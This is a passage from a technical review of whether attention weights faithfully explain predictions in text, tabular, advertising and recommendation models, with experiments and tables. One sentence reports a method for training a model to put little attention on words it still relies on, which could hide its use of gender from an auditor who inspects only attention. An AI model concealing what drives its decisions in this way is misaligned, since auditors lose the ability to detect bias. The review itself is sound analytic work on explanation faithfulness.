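Wiegreffe and Pinter don't require an explanation to be unique, so they don't think an adversarial model that makes the same prediction by attending to "was" proves that the original model ignored "waste". But they concede that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not reveal how it connects inputs with outputs.

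### Single texts, paired texts and translation

Attention plays a smaller role in a film-review classifier than in many other models. The query is the same for every review, so attention just scales each word's contribution up or down. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that this is why altering the weights had so little effect in the earlier experiments. In a task with two texts, by contrast, the weights on one text depend on the other. In translation, for example, the weights on the original sentence change with each word the model produces.

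They altered the weights in all three kinds of task. In SNLI, the paired-text dataset below, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Multi30k is a translation dataset, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

| Attention weights | Film reviews, accuracy | SNLI, accuracy | Multi30k, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
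| Learned | 90.7 | 75.7 | 31.3 |
| Equal in training and testing | 89.9 | 33.9 | 20.9 |
| Equal in testing only | 84.4 | 32.8 | 1.9 |
| Shuffled in testing | 85.6 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

Giving a finished translation model equal attention weights almost destroyed its performance, but a model trained with equal weights scored two thirds as high as the original. The first result measures how much the finished model relies on its weights. Retraining can hide this reliance because it tests how well a different model can perform without them.

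On SNLI, making the attention weights equal reduced accuracy to about a third, which is chance for three labels. This was inevitable because the model's classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors. The second sentence can influence the answer only by changing the weights, so it has no effect when they are all equal. The model therefore depends on its attention weights, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the largest weights mark the most important words.

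Attention may be indispensable in question answering, but in Jain and Wallace's experiments the full ranking by weight agreed with the gradients less well there than in single-text classification. Tau between weights and gradients was 0.20 for questions about CNN news articles and 0.17 to 0.30 for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, compared with 0.37 for the film reviews.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. On film reviews, the annotators found the original weights meaningful in 84 per cent of cases and the shuffled ones in 12 per cent. Shuffling the weights reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 84 per cent on film reviews and from 98 to 24 per cent on bAbI. The original weights looked sensible on both datasets, so their plausibility did not show how much each model depended on them.

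BERT, the language model discussed earlier, did not share this tolerance for shuffled weights, even on single texts. Shuffling the attention weights across its layers substantially reduced its accuracy. BERT is a closer precedent for AutoInt than an LSTM with one attention layer, because BERT and AutoInt both use full self-attention.

### When the pattern of weights carries the message

The SNLI model shows that attention weights can do more than select inputs, because its classifier receives information about the second sentence only through the pattern of weights on the first. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call a related effect a "combinatorial shortcut". In their extreme example, a model attends to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then infer the review's sentiment from the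 position of the attended word, regardless of its meaning.

To test for such shortcuts, they added four meaningless placeholders, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review. The model computed its query from the whole review but could attend only to the first five words and the placeholders. Since the placeholders were the same in every review, a model that used attention only to select informative words should have ignored them.

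The model with the simplest later layer, which just added up the weighted vectors, instead put 68.0 per cent of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93.4 per cent on "B", "C" and "D" for negative ones. A heat map would have shown most of the weight on these letters, which carry no information about the film, and the letters highlighted would have indicated the model's verdict.

Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the later layers with random weights, freezes them, and only then trains the attention layer. The later layers can't learn a code, because random weights contain none. The second keeps ordinary attention but multiplies each training example's loss by

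$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where *y* is the label and *m* is the pattern of attention weights. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90 per cent of those with a certain pattern are. Positive reviews with that pattern then count 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and negative ones 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. After this adjustment, both labels have the same total weight among reviews with the pattern, so the pattern no longer gives the label away.

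The share of attention on the placeholders changed as follows:

| Later layer and review | No remedy | Random weights first | Reweighted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Simple sum, negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| Recurrent network, positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Recurrent network, negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

With the recurrent network, reweighting did not reduce the share for positive reviews, but it made the shares for positive and negative reviews almost equal. A later layer could no longer get much information from the total.

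The test exaggerates the problem, because the first five words of a review reveal little about the verdict and the query already contained information from the rest. It shows that ordinary training can produce a code, but not that most models use one. The remedies also have limits. Bai and colleagues applied them to a system that explains another model's prediction by selecting a few of its inputs, and measured how often the model made the same prediction from those inputs alone. On film reviews, agreement rose from 48.8 per cent to 97.1 per cent when training began with random weights, and to 94.3 per cent with reweighting. On images of handwritten digits, reweighting raised agreement from 94.9 to 99.8 per cent, but beginning with random weights cut it to 66.3 per cent. They suggest that the results differ because a few random words often reveal the tone of a review, whereas a few random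 pixels rarely reveal a digit.

In tabular data, a column with nearly the same value in every row can act as a placeholder. If nearly everyone in a dataset has the same native country, for example, an income model could give that column more attention weight for people it predicts will earn more, and later layers could use the weight as a signal of income. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that native country drives the predictions.

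### Whether anyone can change attention alone

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that no experiment of this kind could ever make attention weights a causal explanation. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, and their argument runs as follows:

1. To explain a prediction causally by an attention weight is to claim that a different weight would have made a difference to the prediction.
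2. Evidence for such a claim must come from an intervention that changes the weight and records the result.
3. The intervention must be "surgical", which means that it holds the other relevant causes fixed.
4. Attention weights depend on earlier layers that also affect the prediction by other routes, so nobody can change the weights and hold everything else fixed.
5. Attention weights therefore can't provide causal explanations.

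Researchers can probably change attention weights alone, despite the claim that this is impossible. Jain and Wallace kept every word vector fixed and overwrote only the weights, which is easy to do in software. In ordinary operation the weights change only when the vectors do, but an intervention is supposed to break that link. Similarly, a technician can turn a thermostat's pointer by hand to learn whether it controls the boiler, even though the temperature normally moves the pointer.

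A narrower version of the objection is sound. Because the weights sum to 1, changing one means changing at least one other. In the three-sentence example, setting the weight of 0.5 to zero raised the score from 0.3 to 0.8 by removing evidence against the prediction. Rescaling the other weights then doubled the score to 1.6. The experiment measures both effects together, so isolating the contribution of a single weight requires deciding where the removed weight should go.

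Grimsley and colleagues extend their conclusion to deep networks in general, because the parts of any deep network depend on one another. That seems too strong. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of a few heads, the model stopped agreeing that a banana is yellow. This result shows the kind of dependence a causal explanation needs, though only for one prompt.

An altered model may also not provide evidence about the original, because overwritten weights can give later layers a mixture unlike any in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to reduce this risk, and Jain and Wallace concede that a model might be very unlikely to compute their adversarial weights. If the output stays the same anyway, the original model's later layers are insensitive to that change for that text, though this may not hold for other texts.

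Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained adversaries avoid impossible weights, but they are different models with different word vectors. In an adversary that attends to "was", the vector at that position may contain more information about "waste" than it did in the original model. The adversaries show what the architecture and the data allow. Intervening on the model that made a particular decision is a better way to find out what drove it, preferably with changes small enough to keep the model close to its normal operation.

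Grimsley and colleagues also make a point that supports the defenders of attention. If a model gives the same answer with strange-looking weights, those weights may reflect a real but unexpected causal route, so their strangeness is not evidence against them. They also warn that apparently causal explanations can mislead people who act on them. For example, someone refused a loan could waste years improving a feature that a heat map highlighted but that had no effect on the decision.

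### The case for input saliency

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why developers who want to know which inputs mattered should use attention weights instead of saliency methods, such as integrated gradients and leave-one-out, which are designed for that purpose. Saliency methods usually follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Critics had tested attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why one would not just use the gradients.

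Sensitivity measures how much the output changes when a feature changes, while saliency measures how much the feature currently contributes. If a model's output is 3 times a feature and the feature is 0, the gradient is 3, so the output is sensitive to the feature. But the feature's saliency, which is the gradient multiplied by the input, is 0. An attention weight can be large or small whatever the feature's sensitivity or saliency.

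The strongest evidence for attention so far came from translation, where the performance of trained models collapsed without it. Yet Bastings and Filippova cite research in which saliency methods were better than attention at matching words with their translations. They also describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that trains a model to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still relying on them. A developer could use this method to hide a model's reliance on gender from a fairness auditor who inspects only the attention weights.

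Saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word, like other interventions, can create an input unlike any in the training data. Bastings and Filippova add that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores for individual words explains a decision only in a very narrow sense.

That last limitation rules out both LIME and leave-one-out as ways to detect feature interactions. Suppose a model gives "not good" a positive score of 0.1, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.4 and neither word 0.5. Deleting "not" from the phrase raises the score by 0.8 and deleting "good" raises it by 0.3, but only the mixed difference, 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7, shows that the words interact. The case for saliency over attention is strong for finding which inputs mattered, but finding which pairs interacted requires a method that changes both inputs. Bastings and Filippova mention one such candidate,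 an extension of integrated gradients to pairs of features.

### Generative language models

Most of the early experiments used classifiers with a single attention layer. Kadem and Zheng describe a shift from reading weights to switching off whole heads in language models with many layers and heads. Researchers either set a head's output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. Using the average keeps the inputs to later layers closer to their usual values. Redundancy also complicates these results, because removing one of two heads that do the same job has little effect, while removing both may greatly reduce performance.

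In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) moved attention towards particular words. In small language models, the average attention to a word falls steeply with distance. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context to later words, and asked whether more attention to these function words would help.

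They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word, in every head and layer. Adding 2 multiplies the exponential of a score by 7.4, but most of this increase cancels out in the softmax because so many words receive the same constant. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on function words rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though in only two runs. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing more than it controls it.

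The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Training has already adjusted the attention weights to predict text well, so pushing them in one direction would probably not improve predictions even if predictions depended heavily on them. A better test would record how much the predictions change, for better or worse. Dangal and Shakya report their results as points of "degradation", but their formula for degradation compares attention weights at two distances, so it's unclear how far the points measure the model's behaviour. They also confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens.

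Dangal and Shakya's retrieval test measures behaviour more directly. Each model read four invented facts about people with rare names and then a cue for one of them. It succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, and the chance rate was about 25 per cent. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. This result fits what the decline in attention would predict, because attention had fallen less in OPT (82 per cent) than in LLaMA (90 per cent), though Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite.

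The trend within each model is harder to explain if average attention limits retrieval. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36 to 84 per cent, even though attention fell sharply. But the spacing between the facts also grew, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Dangal and Shakya also replaced words in the text. In OPT, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. Prepositions seem to matter to this model, even though extra attention to them made almost no difference overall. Dangal and Shakya argue that a word contributes more through the information in its vector than through the amount of attention it receives. That would fit Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that an attention weight can be misleading unless the length of the vector it multiplies is also considered.

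All of these models are small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya changed every head in the same way. Kamath and colleagues' more selective changes had clear effects on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model. The same change may help in some heads and do harm in others, so a small net effect is compatible with strong effects in particular heads.

The early finding that generalizes best is that a weight's size is a poor measure of an input's influence unless one also knows what the input's vector contains and how later layers use it. The finding that shuffling attention weights has little effect came mainly from single-text classifiers with one attention layer. It generalizes poorly, since shuffling severely reduced the performance of BERT and translation models.

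Mixing information before attention is at least as serious a problem in deep language models as it was in LSTMs, because every layer mixes the vectors again. Models of tabular features may avoid this problem in their first attention layer, where each vector comes from a single column. That layer resembles the text models without an LSTM, in which attention ranked individual inputs about as well as gradients did. AutoInt's second and third layers attend to vectors that already combine several columns, so their weights are more like those of the LSTM models.

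## Experiments that alter attention weights in tabular, recommendation and advertising models

The experiments on text models mostly recorded whether a prediction changed, but a fairness auditor needs to know which features widen the gap between groups. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021, revised for a workshop in 2022) describes experiments that set the attention on one feature at a time to zero and measured the effect on accuracy and on the demographic parity gap.

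### Zeroing one feature at a time

The classifier in these experiments is simpler than AutoInt or FairInt. It has one learned query vector, *w*, which is the same for everyone:

$$H = \tanh(E), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(w^\top H), \qquad r = \tanh(E\alpha^\top)$$

The columns of *E* are the features' embeddings, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two further layers turn the mixture *r* into a prediction. The vector α holds one weight per feature, so the model has no weights for pairs of features.

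This design makes it unusually easy to isolate a feature's effect by changing its attention weight, because a feature's score depends on that feature alone and no residual connection carries it past the attention step. A diagram in the 2022 version of *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* shows the remaining weights being rescaled after one is set to zero. With that rescaling, zeroing gender's weight removes all of gender's influence on the prediction. If the weights were not rescaled and gender had a weight of 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women, the other weights would add up to 0.6 for men and 0.8 for women, and this difference could affect the output of later layers.

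The method for reducing bias has four steps:

1. Make predictions with the original weights and record the parity gap.
2. Set one feature's weight to zero in every case, predict again and record the new gap. Restore the weight and repeat for each of the other features.
3. List every feature whose removal made the gap smaller or left it unchanged.
4. Multiply the weights of all the listed features by a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and make the final predictions.

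Multiplying the listed features' attention weights by 0 removes those features completely, while multiplying by a larger number preserves more accuracy. An auditor can later choose a different sensitive attribute or fairness measure without retraining the model.

One weakness is that the method tests features separately but then shrinks their attention weights together. Suppose the rate of positive predictions is 10 percentage points higher for men than for women. Two features contribute 8 points each, and the others contribute −6 in total. Removing either feature leaves a gap of 2 points, but removing both puts women ahead by 6 points.

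On the Adult dataset, zeroing the attention weights of all the listed features reduced the parity gap to 0.012, with an accuracy of 0.77. A standard method that adjusts a finished model's decisions (Hardt et al., 2016) gave almost the same result, with a gap of 0.013 and the same accuracy. Always predicting a low income gives an accuracy of 0.75, so both methods removed most of what the classifier had learned. For equalized odds, zeroing produced a smaller gap than the standard method (0.027 against 0.047), and both had an accuracy of 0.81.

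### Two synthetic scenarios

The researchers also tested the method on invented data with three features: a sensitive attribute, a predictor of the label, and random noise.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is 1 | In half of cases | In half of cases |
| Sensitive attribute is 1 | In 90% of cases, whatever the predictor | In 90% of cases if the predictor is 1, 10% if it is 0 |
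| Label is positive | In 90% of cases if the predictor is 1, 10% if it is 0 | In 70% of cases if the predictor is 1, 30% if it is 0 |

In the first scenario, a classifier that followed only the predictor would be right 90 per cent of the time and have no parity gap. The trained model also used the sensitive attribute to some extent, which the researchers attributed to limited data and the small size of one group. Removing the sensitive attribute made the model fairer, removing the predictor drastically reduced its accuracy, and removing the noise had very little effect.

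Removing the predictor also widened the gap. The 2021 version infers that the predictor had been helping the model to be fair, because without it the model has to rely on the sensitive attribute. But this explanation describes a model without its main source of information, which may behave quite differently from the intact model.

In the second scenario, the predictor is a proxy for the sensitive attribute. It is 1 for 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, so a classifier that used only the predictor would have a parity gap of 80 percentage points. Removing the sensitive attribute had little effect on accuracy or fairness, while removing the proxy sharply reduced accuracy and the parity gap. The trained model therefore seems to have made little use of the sensitive attribute. If it had switched to that attribute when the proxy was removed, the gap would have risen to 100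 points and accuracy would still have been 66 per cent.

These datasets differ in how strongly their features depend on each other, although the paper describes them as controlling how features "interact". In both scenarios, the label depends only on the predictor, so the data contain no interaction for the method to detect.

### Biographies of nurses and dentists

The researchers then applied the approach to classifying short biographies as those of nurses or dentists. They measured bias as the difference between men and women in the true positive rate for each occupation. They trained one version of the model on biographies with names and gendered words masked. They trained another on the full texts and changed its attention to the gendered words only at test time.

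| Model | Gap for nurses | Gap for dentists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.1905 | 0.0474 | 0.958 |
| Gendered words masked before training | 0.0616 | 0.0380 | 0.946 |
| Attention altered after training | 0.0251 | 0.0202 | 0.951 |

The gap for nurses fell by 87 per cent, far more than the variation between runs could explain. The differences in accuracy are all within about one standard deviation. Altering the attention may have worked better than masking because a model trained without "she" has to learn from whatever else correlates with gender, whereas a model trained on the full text can rely on "she", which the altered attention then removes at test time. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

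The result of the intervention is good evidence that gendered words caused most of the gap for nurses, and it would be equally strong if those words had had small attention weights. The list of words came with the dataset, so the experiment did not test whether someone could have found them by looking for large weights or by using the method's own search.

The paper also shows that the altered model's three most attended words are more sensible and include "R.N." (registered nurse) instead of gendered words. But lowering the weights on gendered words automatically moves them down the ranking, so the new top words add little evidence about what drives the model's decisions.

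### Why an interaction requires joint removal

All these results concern the removal of single features, or of a whole list of words at once. To find an interaction, an auditor has to remove two features separately and together. Suppose two income models have the following parity gaps, in percentage points:

| Features removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Gender | 15 | 15 |
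| Relationship | 8 | 8 |
| Gender and relationship | 3 | 8 |
| Mixed difference | 0 | 5 |

Removing gender or relationship alone gives the same results in both models, so only removing both features distinguishes them. In model A, removing gender reduces the gap by 5 points whether or not relationship is present. In model B, removing gender reduces the gap only while relationship is present, so the two features widen the gap in combination. For each synthetic scenario, the 2022 version plots a run with both the sensitive attribute and the predictor zeroed, but it does not use that run to calculate an interaction.

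Parity gaps are usually absolute values, which can create an apparent interaction. In the earlier example, the signed gap was 10 points with both features, 2 with either one removed, and −6 with both removed, so the mixed difference was 10 − 2 − 2 − 6 = 0. Using the absolute value of −6 would change the result to 12.

The cut-off for a positive decision can also create an interaction in the gap when there is none in the log-odds. Suppose the predictor in the first scenario adds 2 or −2 to the log-odds, the sensitive attribute adds 0.5 or −0.5, and removing either feature deletes only its own term. With both features present, the predictor determines every decision and the gap is zero. Without the predictor, the sensitive attribute determines every decision and the gap is 100 points. The gap is also zero without the sensitive attribute and without both features. The mixed difference is therefore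 −100 points in the gap, although it is zero in the log-odds.

A third problem is that rescaling the remaining attention weights after removing a feature can create an apparent interaction. Suppose features A, B and C have fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before rescaling, and contribute 1, 1 and 0 per unit of weight to an output that adds them up. The output is 0.8 with all three features, 0.6 without A, 0.71 without B and 0 without both. The mixed difference (0.8 − 0.6 − 0.71 + 0) is −0.51, only because removing one feature gives the others more weight. Without rescaling, the outputs would be 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, and the mixed difference would be zero.

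A joint test is therefore cleaner if the auditor changes both features' values in the input, lets the model compute its own attention weights, and measures the mixed difference in log-odds before looking at the gap.

### Whether removal puts a model in an unfamiliar state

As in the text models, zeroing a weight can produce a mixture unlike any in training, even after the remaining weights are rescaled. A large change in the output could then mean either that the feature was important or that the later layers work poorly on unfamiliar mixtures.

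This problem complicates a recent test on hospital data. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) present a model that forecasts vital signs and laboratory results from each variable's latest value, its recent slope and the time since its last measurement. For each forecast, they zeroed the three variables with the largest attention weights and rescaled the rest. On a dataset with 37 variables, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 from its normal level of about 0.002. Zeroing the three variables with the smallest weights lowered it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

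The contrast is less informative than it looks because the smallest weights make up almost none of the mixture, so removing them could hardly change the forecast. In one forecast of blood lactate, the three largest weights added up to 0.50. Removing three random variables, or three chosen by another measure of importance, would be a harder test. Joshi and Hauskrecht also removed the variables as a group, so the experiment can't separate their individual effects from their interactions.

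The size of the increase is also suspicious. The model starts from a variable's last observed value and uses attention only to compute corrections, so if it only lacked useful information, it could do no worse than leave that value unchanged. But for oxygen saturation, the error rose 131-fold, from 0.0015 to 0.1996. If repeating the last value gives a much smaller error than 0.1996, the altered model's corrections are making the forecast worse, which would suggest that the model is in a state it wasn't trained to handle.

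This model's weights are also doubtful as explanations because its equations calculate them without using the variables' measured values. The queries are fixed for each variable, and the keys depend only on whether and when the variables were last measured. Joshi and Hauskrecht nevertheless explain the weights for a patient with very high lactate by the physiology of that condition. For example, they connect bicarbonate's weight of 0.22 with the body's acid balance. A patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have had the same weights.

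Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, used a method that helps to tell whether altering a model removes information or only changes its form. They studied models that predict the labels of new rows from a table of labelled rows, without further training. In one of these, TabICLv2, they zeroed the last block of the network that compresses each row into a vector. A simple classifier trained on the intact model's vectors had an accuracy of 0.812 on those vectors and 0.555 on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors reached 0.752, so about three quarters of the drop in accuracy came from information that was still present but in a form the first classifier couldn't use.

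Biloš and colleagues removed a whole block in that experiment, but one could run the same test on an attention weight by setting it to zero and retraining only the layers after it. If accuracy recovered, the drop measured before retraining would overstate how much information the feature had supplied. That drop would still show how much the original model's accuracy depended on the weight.

They also replaced the attention between rows in one late layer of TabPFNv2 with equal weights, and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common label. A vote among the labelled rows, weighted by that layer's original attention, was right 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for the full model, so here the weights come close to explaining which rows a prediction depends on. The same kind of vote was right only 47.0 per cent of the time with TabICLv2,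 which is just as accurate as TabPFNv2. These weights connect rows of the table, so even in TabPFNv2 they don't show which features interact.

### Shuffled weights in an advertising model

*LiDDA* (Bencina, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at LinkedIn that divides the credit for a conversion, such as a sale or sign-up, among the emails and ads that came before it. The model predicts whether a sequence of emails and ads will lead to a conversion, and LinkedIn treats each one's share of the attention as its share of the credit. The model has only one attention layer, which it applies directly to the emails and ads. An initial version with a recurrent network before the attention layer gave too much credit to the end of the sequence.

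Bencina and colleagues tested whether the weights affect the predictions by randomly shuffling them within each sequence at test time. They repeated the experiment 30 times and compared AUC on the same held-out data. The median AUC was 0.956 with the normal weights and 0.928 with the shuffled ones, and the shuffled results also varied more. They conclude that the weights have some explanatory power.

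The drop shows that the weights matter overall, but it is modest, since the shuffled model kept about 94 per cent of its advantage over chance. Bencina and colleagues note that sequences ending in a conversion contain noticeably different contacts from those that don't, which makes the task easier. Shuffling the weights doesn't change the contacts.

The drop does not show that each weight is accurate. Suppose an email, an ad and a second ad have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the email contributes 2 per unit of weight while the ads contribute nothing. Shuffling the weights gives the email an average weight of one third, so the average score falls from 1.2 to 0.67 and predictions get worse. Yet the original weights give the first ad 30 per cent of the credit, although it contributes nothing. An AUC for the whole dataset can't reveal this kind of error.

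Bencina and colleagues also ran three experiments with real customers. In each, they withheld certain emails from a randomly chosen group and estimated what share of conversions the emails had caused. They compared this with the emails' share of the attention, and with the fall in the model's predicted conversions when they deleted the emails from its input:

| Share due to the emails | Experiment with customers | Attention weights | Deletion from the model's input |
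|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 9.68% | 7.65% | 12.54% |
| Test 2 | 14.05% | 14.96% | 19.61% |
| Test 3 | 12.54% | 15.21% | 9.54% |

The attention shares did not differ significantly from the experimental results, but the experiments were imprecise. In the first test, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.47 to 20.02 per cent, so quite different attention shares would also have been consistent with the result.

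Attention agrees less well with deletion, which measures what influenced the model, than with the experiments, which measure what influenced the customers. The emails in the third test are the most important of the three sets according to attention but the least important according to deletion. In the first test, the confidence intervals for the two methods do not overlap. The weights could therefore be a reasonable guide to how well the emails worked without accurately showing how the model made its predictions.

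Bencina and colleagues found better agreement between attention and the model's response to each contact when they compared the two across whole marketing channels. The largest channel received 53.4 per cent of the attention and 52.3 per cent of the credit calculated from the model's responses. The smallest received 1.5 per cent of the attention but 3.8 per cent of the credit. Errors for individual contacts can cancel out when averaged over a channel.

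The system can also penalise the model during training when its attention shares differ from the shares given by a separate statistical model of LinkedIn's marketing. This may make the credit more realistic, but it makes the weights weaker evidence about the predictions, because training then adjusts them to match the other model as well as to predict.

### Recommendations based on paths

Some recommenders justify a suggestion with a path through a network of users, products, brands and categories. For example, a path might run from a customer to a guitar they bought, then to the guitar's brand, then to an effects pedal. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, tested whether attention weights identify the paths that matter. They trained a recommender ten times and tracked the attention weights of 100 paths. The weights varied little between runs for only 16 per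 cent of the paths.

Attention weights that vary between training runs are not necessarily wrong, because each run produces a different model, and these models may rely on different paths. Li and colleagues' alternative measure was much more stable over ten runs. If both measures came from the same retrained models, this suggests that the models used the paths in similar ways even though their attention weights differed. However, the two measures have different scales, so comparing their spread directly may exaggerate the difference in stability.

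The alternative measures how far a small change to a path can lower the recommendation score. For each path, it looks for a change γ to the path's embedding that minimises

$$\|\gamma\|_2^2 + a\,\|\gamma\|_1 + \lambda \max(0,\; b - \Delta s)$$

where Δ*s* is the drop in the score and *a*, *b* and λ are fixed numbers. The first two terms keep the change small. The third penalises any drop smaller than *b*. The drop that results is the path's importance. A second version replaces products, brands or categories on the paths with similar ones, and uses reinforcement learning to find a few replacements that lower the score a lot.

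Li and colleagues then gave the recommender only the selected paths and measured how far its scores moved from the originals. A smaller error means that the selected paths were closer to sufficient:

| Paths selected by | Musical instruments | Automotive | Toys and games | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.337 | 0.492 |
| Attention weight | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.263 | 0.045 |
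| Changes to embeddings | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| Replacements on paths | 0.261 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0007 |

Attention was slightly worse than random choice on the automotive data but far better on MovieLens, though the numbers of paths were similar but not identical. TMER, another recommender with attention, had errors of 0.160, 0.044 and 0.009 on the last three datasets with fewer paths, so the poor result on automotive products may be specific to Li and colleagues' recommender.

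Their other tests are less convincing. They added an irrelevant path from a distant user and found that attention did not give it a distinctly low weight. But if the recommender used that path, a substantial weight would accurately reflect a bad decision. They also criticise attention for favouring paths through the very general category "Musical Instrument", but this objection concerns how informative the explanation is for a customer.

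Removing both the recommender's attention layers and the module that adds path information to the products meant that the right product appeared in the top 20 in 37 per cent fewer cases. Even so, the attention weights were often a poor guide to which paths mattered.

### Recommendations based on past choices

Baumhauer (2021) came to a more favourable view of attention in *Is attention explanation?*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh. He studied two recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, which use self-attention over a customer's past choices to predict the next one. He trained them on data about films, video games and beauty products, and ranked each customer's past items by raw attention and by attention rollout, which combines weights across layers. He then compared these rankings with rankings by the length of each item's gradient and by the size of its Shapley value, which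 is the item's average effect on the score when added to different subsets of the other items.

The average rank correlations for SASRec with three attention layers were:

| Measures compared | MovieLens | Steam games | Beauty | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention and gradients | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Last-layer attention and gradients | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
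| Rollout and gradients | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rollout and Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The results for the last layer may be weaker because mixing in earlier layers makes the weights harder to assign to particular items. Rollout corrects for much of this mixing. But some of its agreement with gradients is to be expected, because a larger weight makes the output more sensitive to the item, as Baumhauer acknowledges for first-layer attention. Rollout agreed much less with Shapley values, which depend on how the output changes when items are present or absent.

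Baumhauer also deleted items in order of importance and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next choice changed. Attention, rollout and gradients all did better than a random order, and about equally well. Serrano and Smith, by contrast, found that gradients ranked inputs better than attention did in text classifiers. For SASRec, all three methods also did better than Shapley values, possibly because he calculated the Shapley values for the score of a single item, while the deletion test measured changes in the probabilities of every item.

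The thesis reports only one training run per setting, so it can't show whether retraining would change the rankings, which was the main problem Li and colleagues found. Its evidence also concerns individual past choices rather than interactions between them, because Baumhauer deleted more and more items from each history but did not compare the effect of deleting two items together with the effects of deleting each alone.

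An example in the thesis shows how the lack of a sign in attention weights could mislead a customer. SASRec recommended the James Bond film *Goldfinger* to someone who had watched *E.T.* Both rollout and Shapley values ranked *E.T.* as important, but its Shapley value was negative, meaning that it had made the recommendation less likely. An explanation based on attention alone could have told the viewer that the system suggested *Goldfinger* because they had watched *E.T.*

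## Tests on synthetic data whose structure is known

Nobody knows which features interact in film ratings or hospital records, so researchers can't check attention weights learned from such data against a correct answer. *Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning Should Learn Feature Interactions, Not Just Make Predictions* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and Schoonhoven, 2025) points out that for each of five models that learn a graph of features, the developers published the learned graph for one or a few real datasets and defended it by the meaning of the feature names. The developers of another model, Table2Graph, used synthetic data with known interactions, but they compared the learned graph with the true one only by eye.

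Researchers write the rule that generates a synthetic table, so they know its structure in advance. But attention weights are supposed to explain the model, which may not follow that rule. The model may miss an interaction in the data or reach the same predictions in another way. A faithful explanation of that model would differ from the rule.

### Scoring attention against a known graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues generated six datasets with ten features each. Three came from multivariate normal distributions. For each one, they drew a random graph that joined each pair of features with probability 0.267, which gives about 12 edges among the 45 pairs. They then chose a distribution in which any two features without an edge are independent once the other eight are known. The other three datasets came from structural causal models, which compute each feature from its causes with a non-linear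 function, such as (x₁x₂ + x₁²)/2, and add noise.

Dubbeldam and colleagues picked one feature in each dataset as the target and trained four models to predict it from the other nine. FT-Transformer and T2G-Former use self-attention among the features, and Fi-GNN has attention weights on the edges of a graph. INCE learns a vector for each edge, from which its developers compute an interaction strength. For the three models with attention, Dubbeldam and colleagues averaged the weights over cases, heads and layers. They then computed an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a larger weight than a randomly chosen missing edge. For comparison, they included BDgraph, a statistical method that estimates the graph directly.

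With 4,000 training rows, the AUCs were:

| Model | Normal 1 | Normal 2 | Normal 3 | Causal 1 | Causal 2 | Causal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Fi-GNN | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
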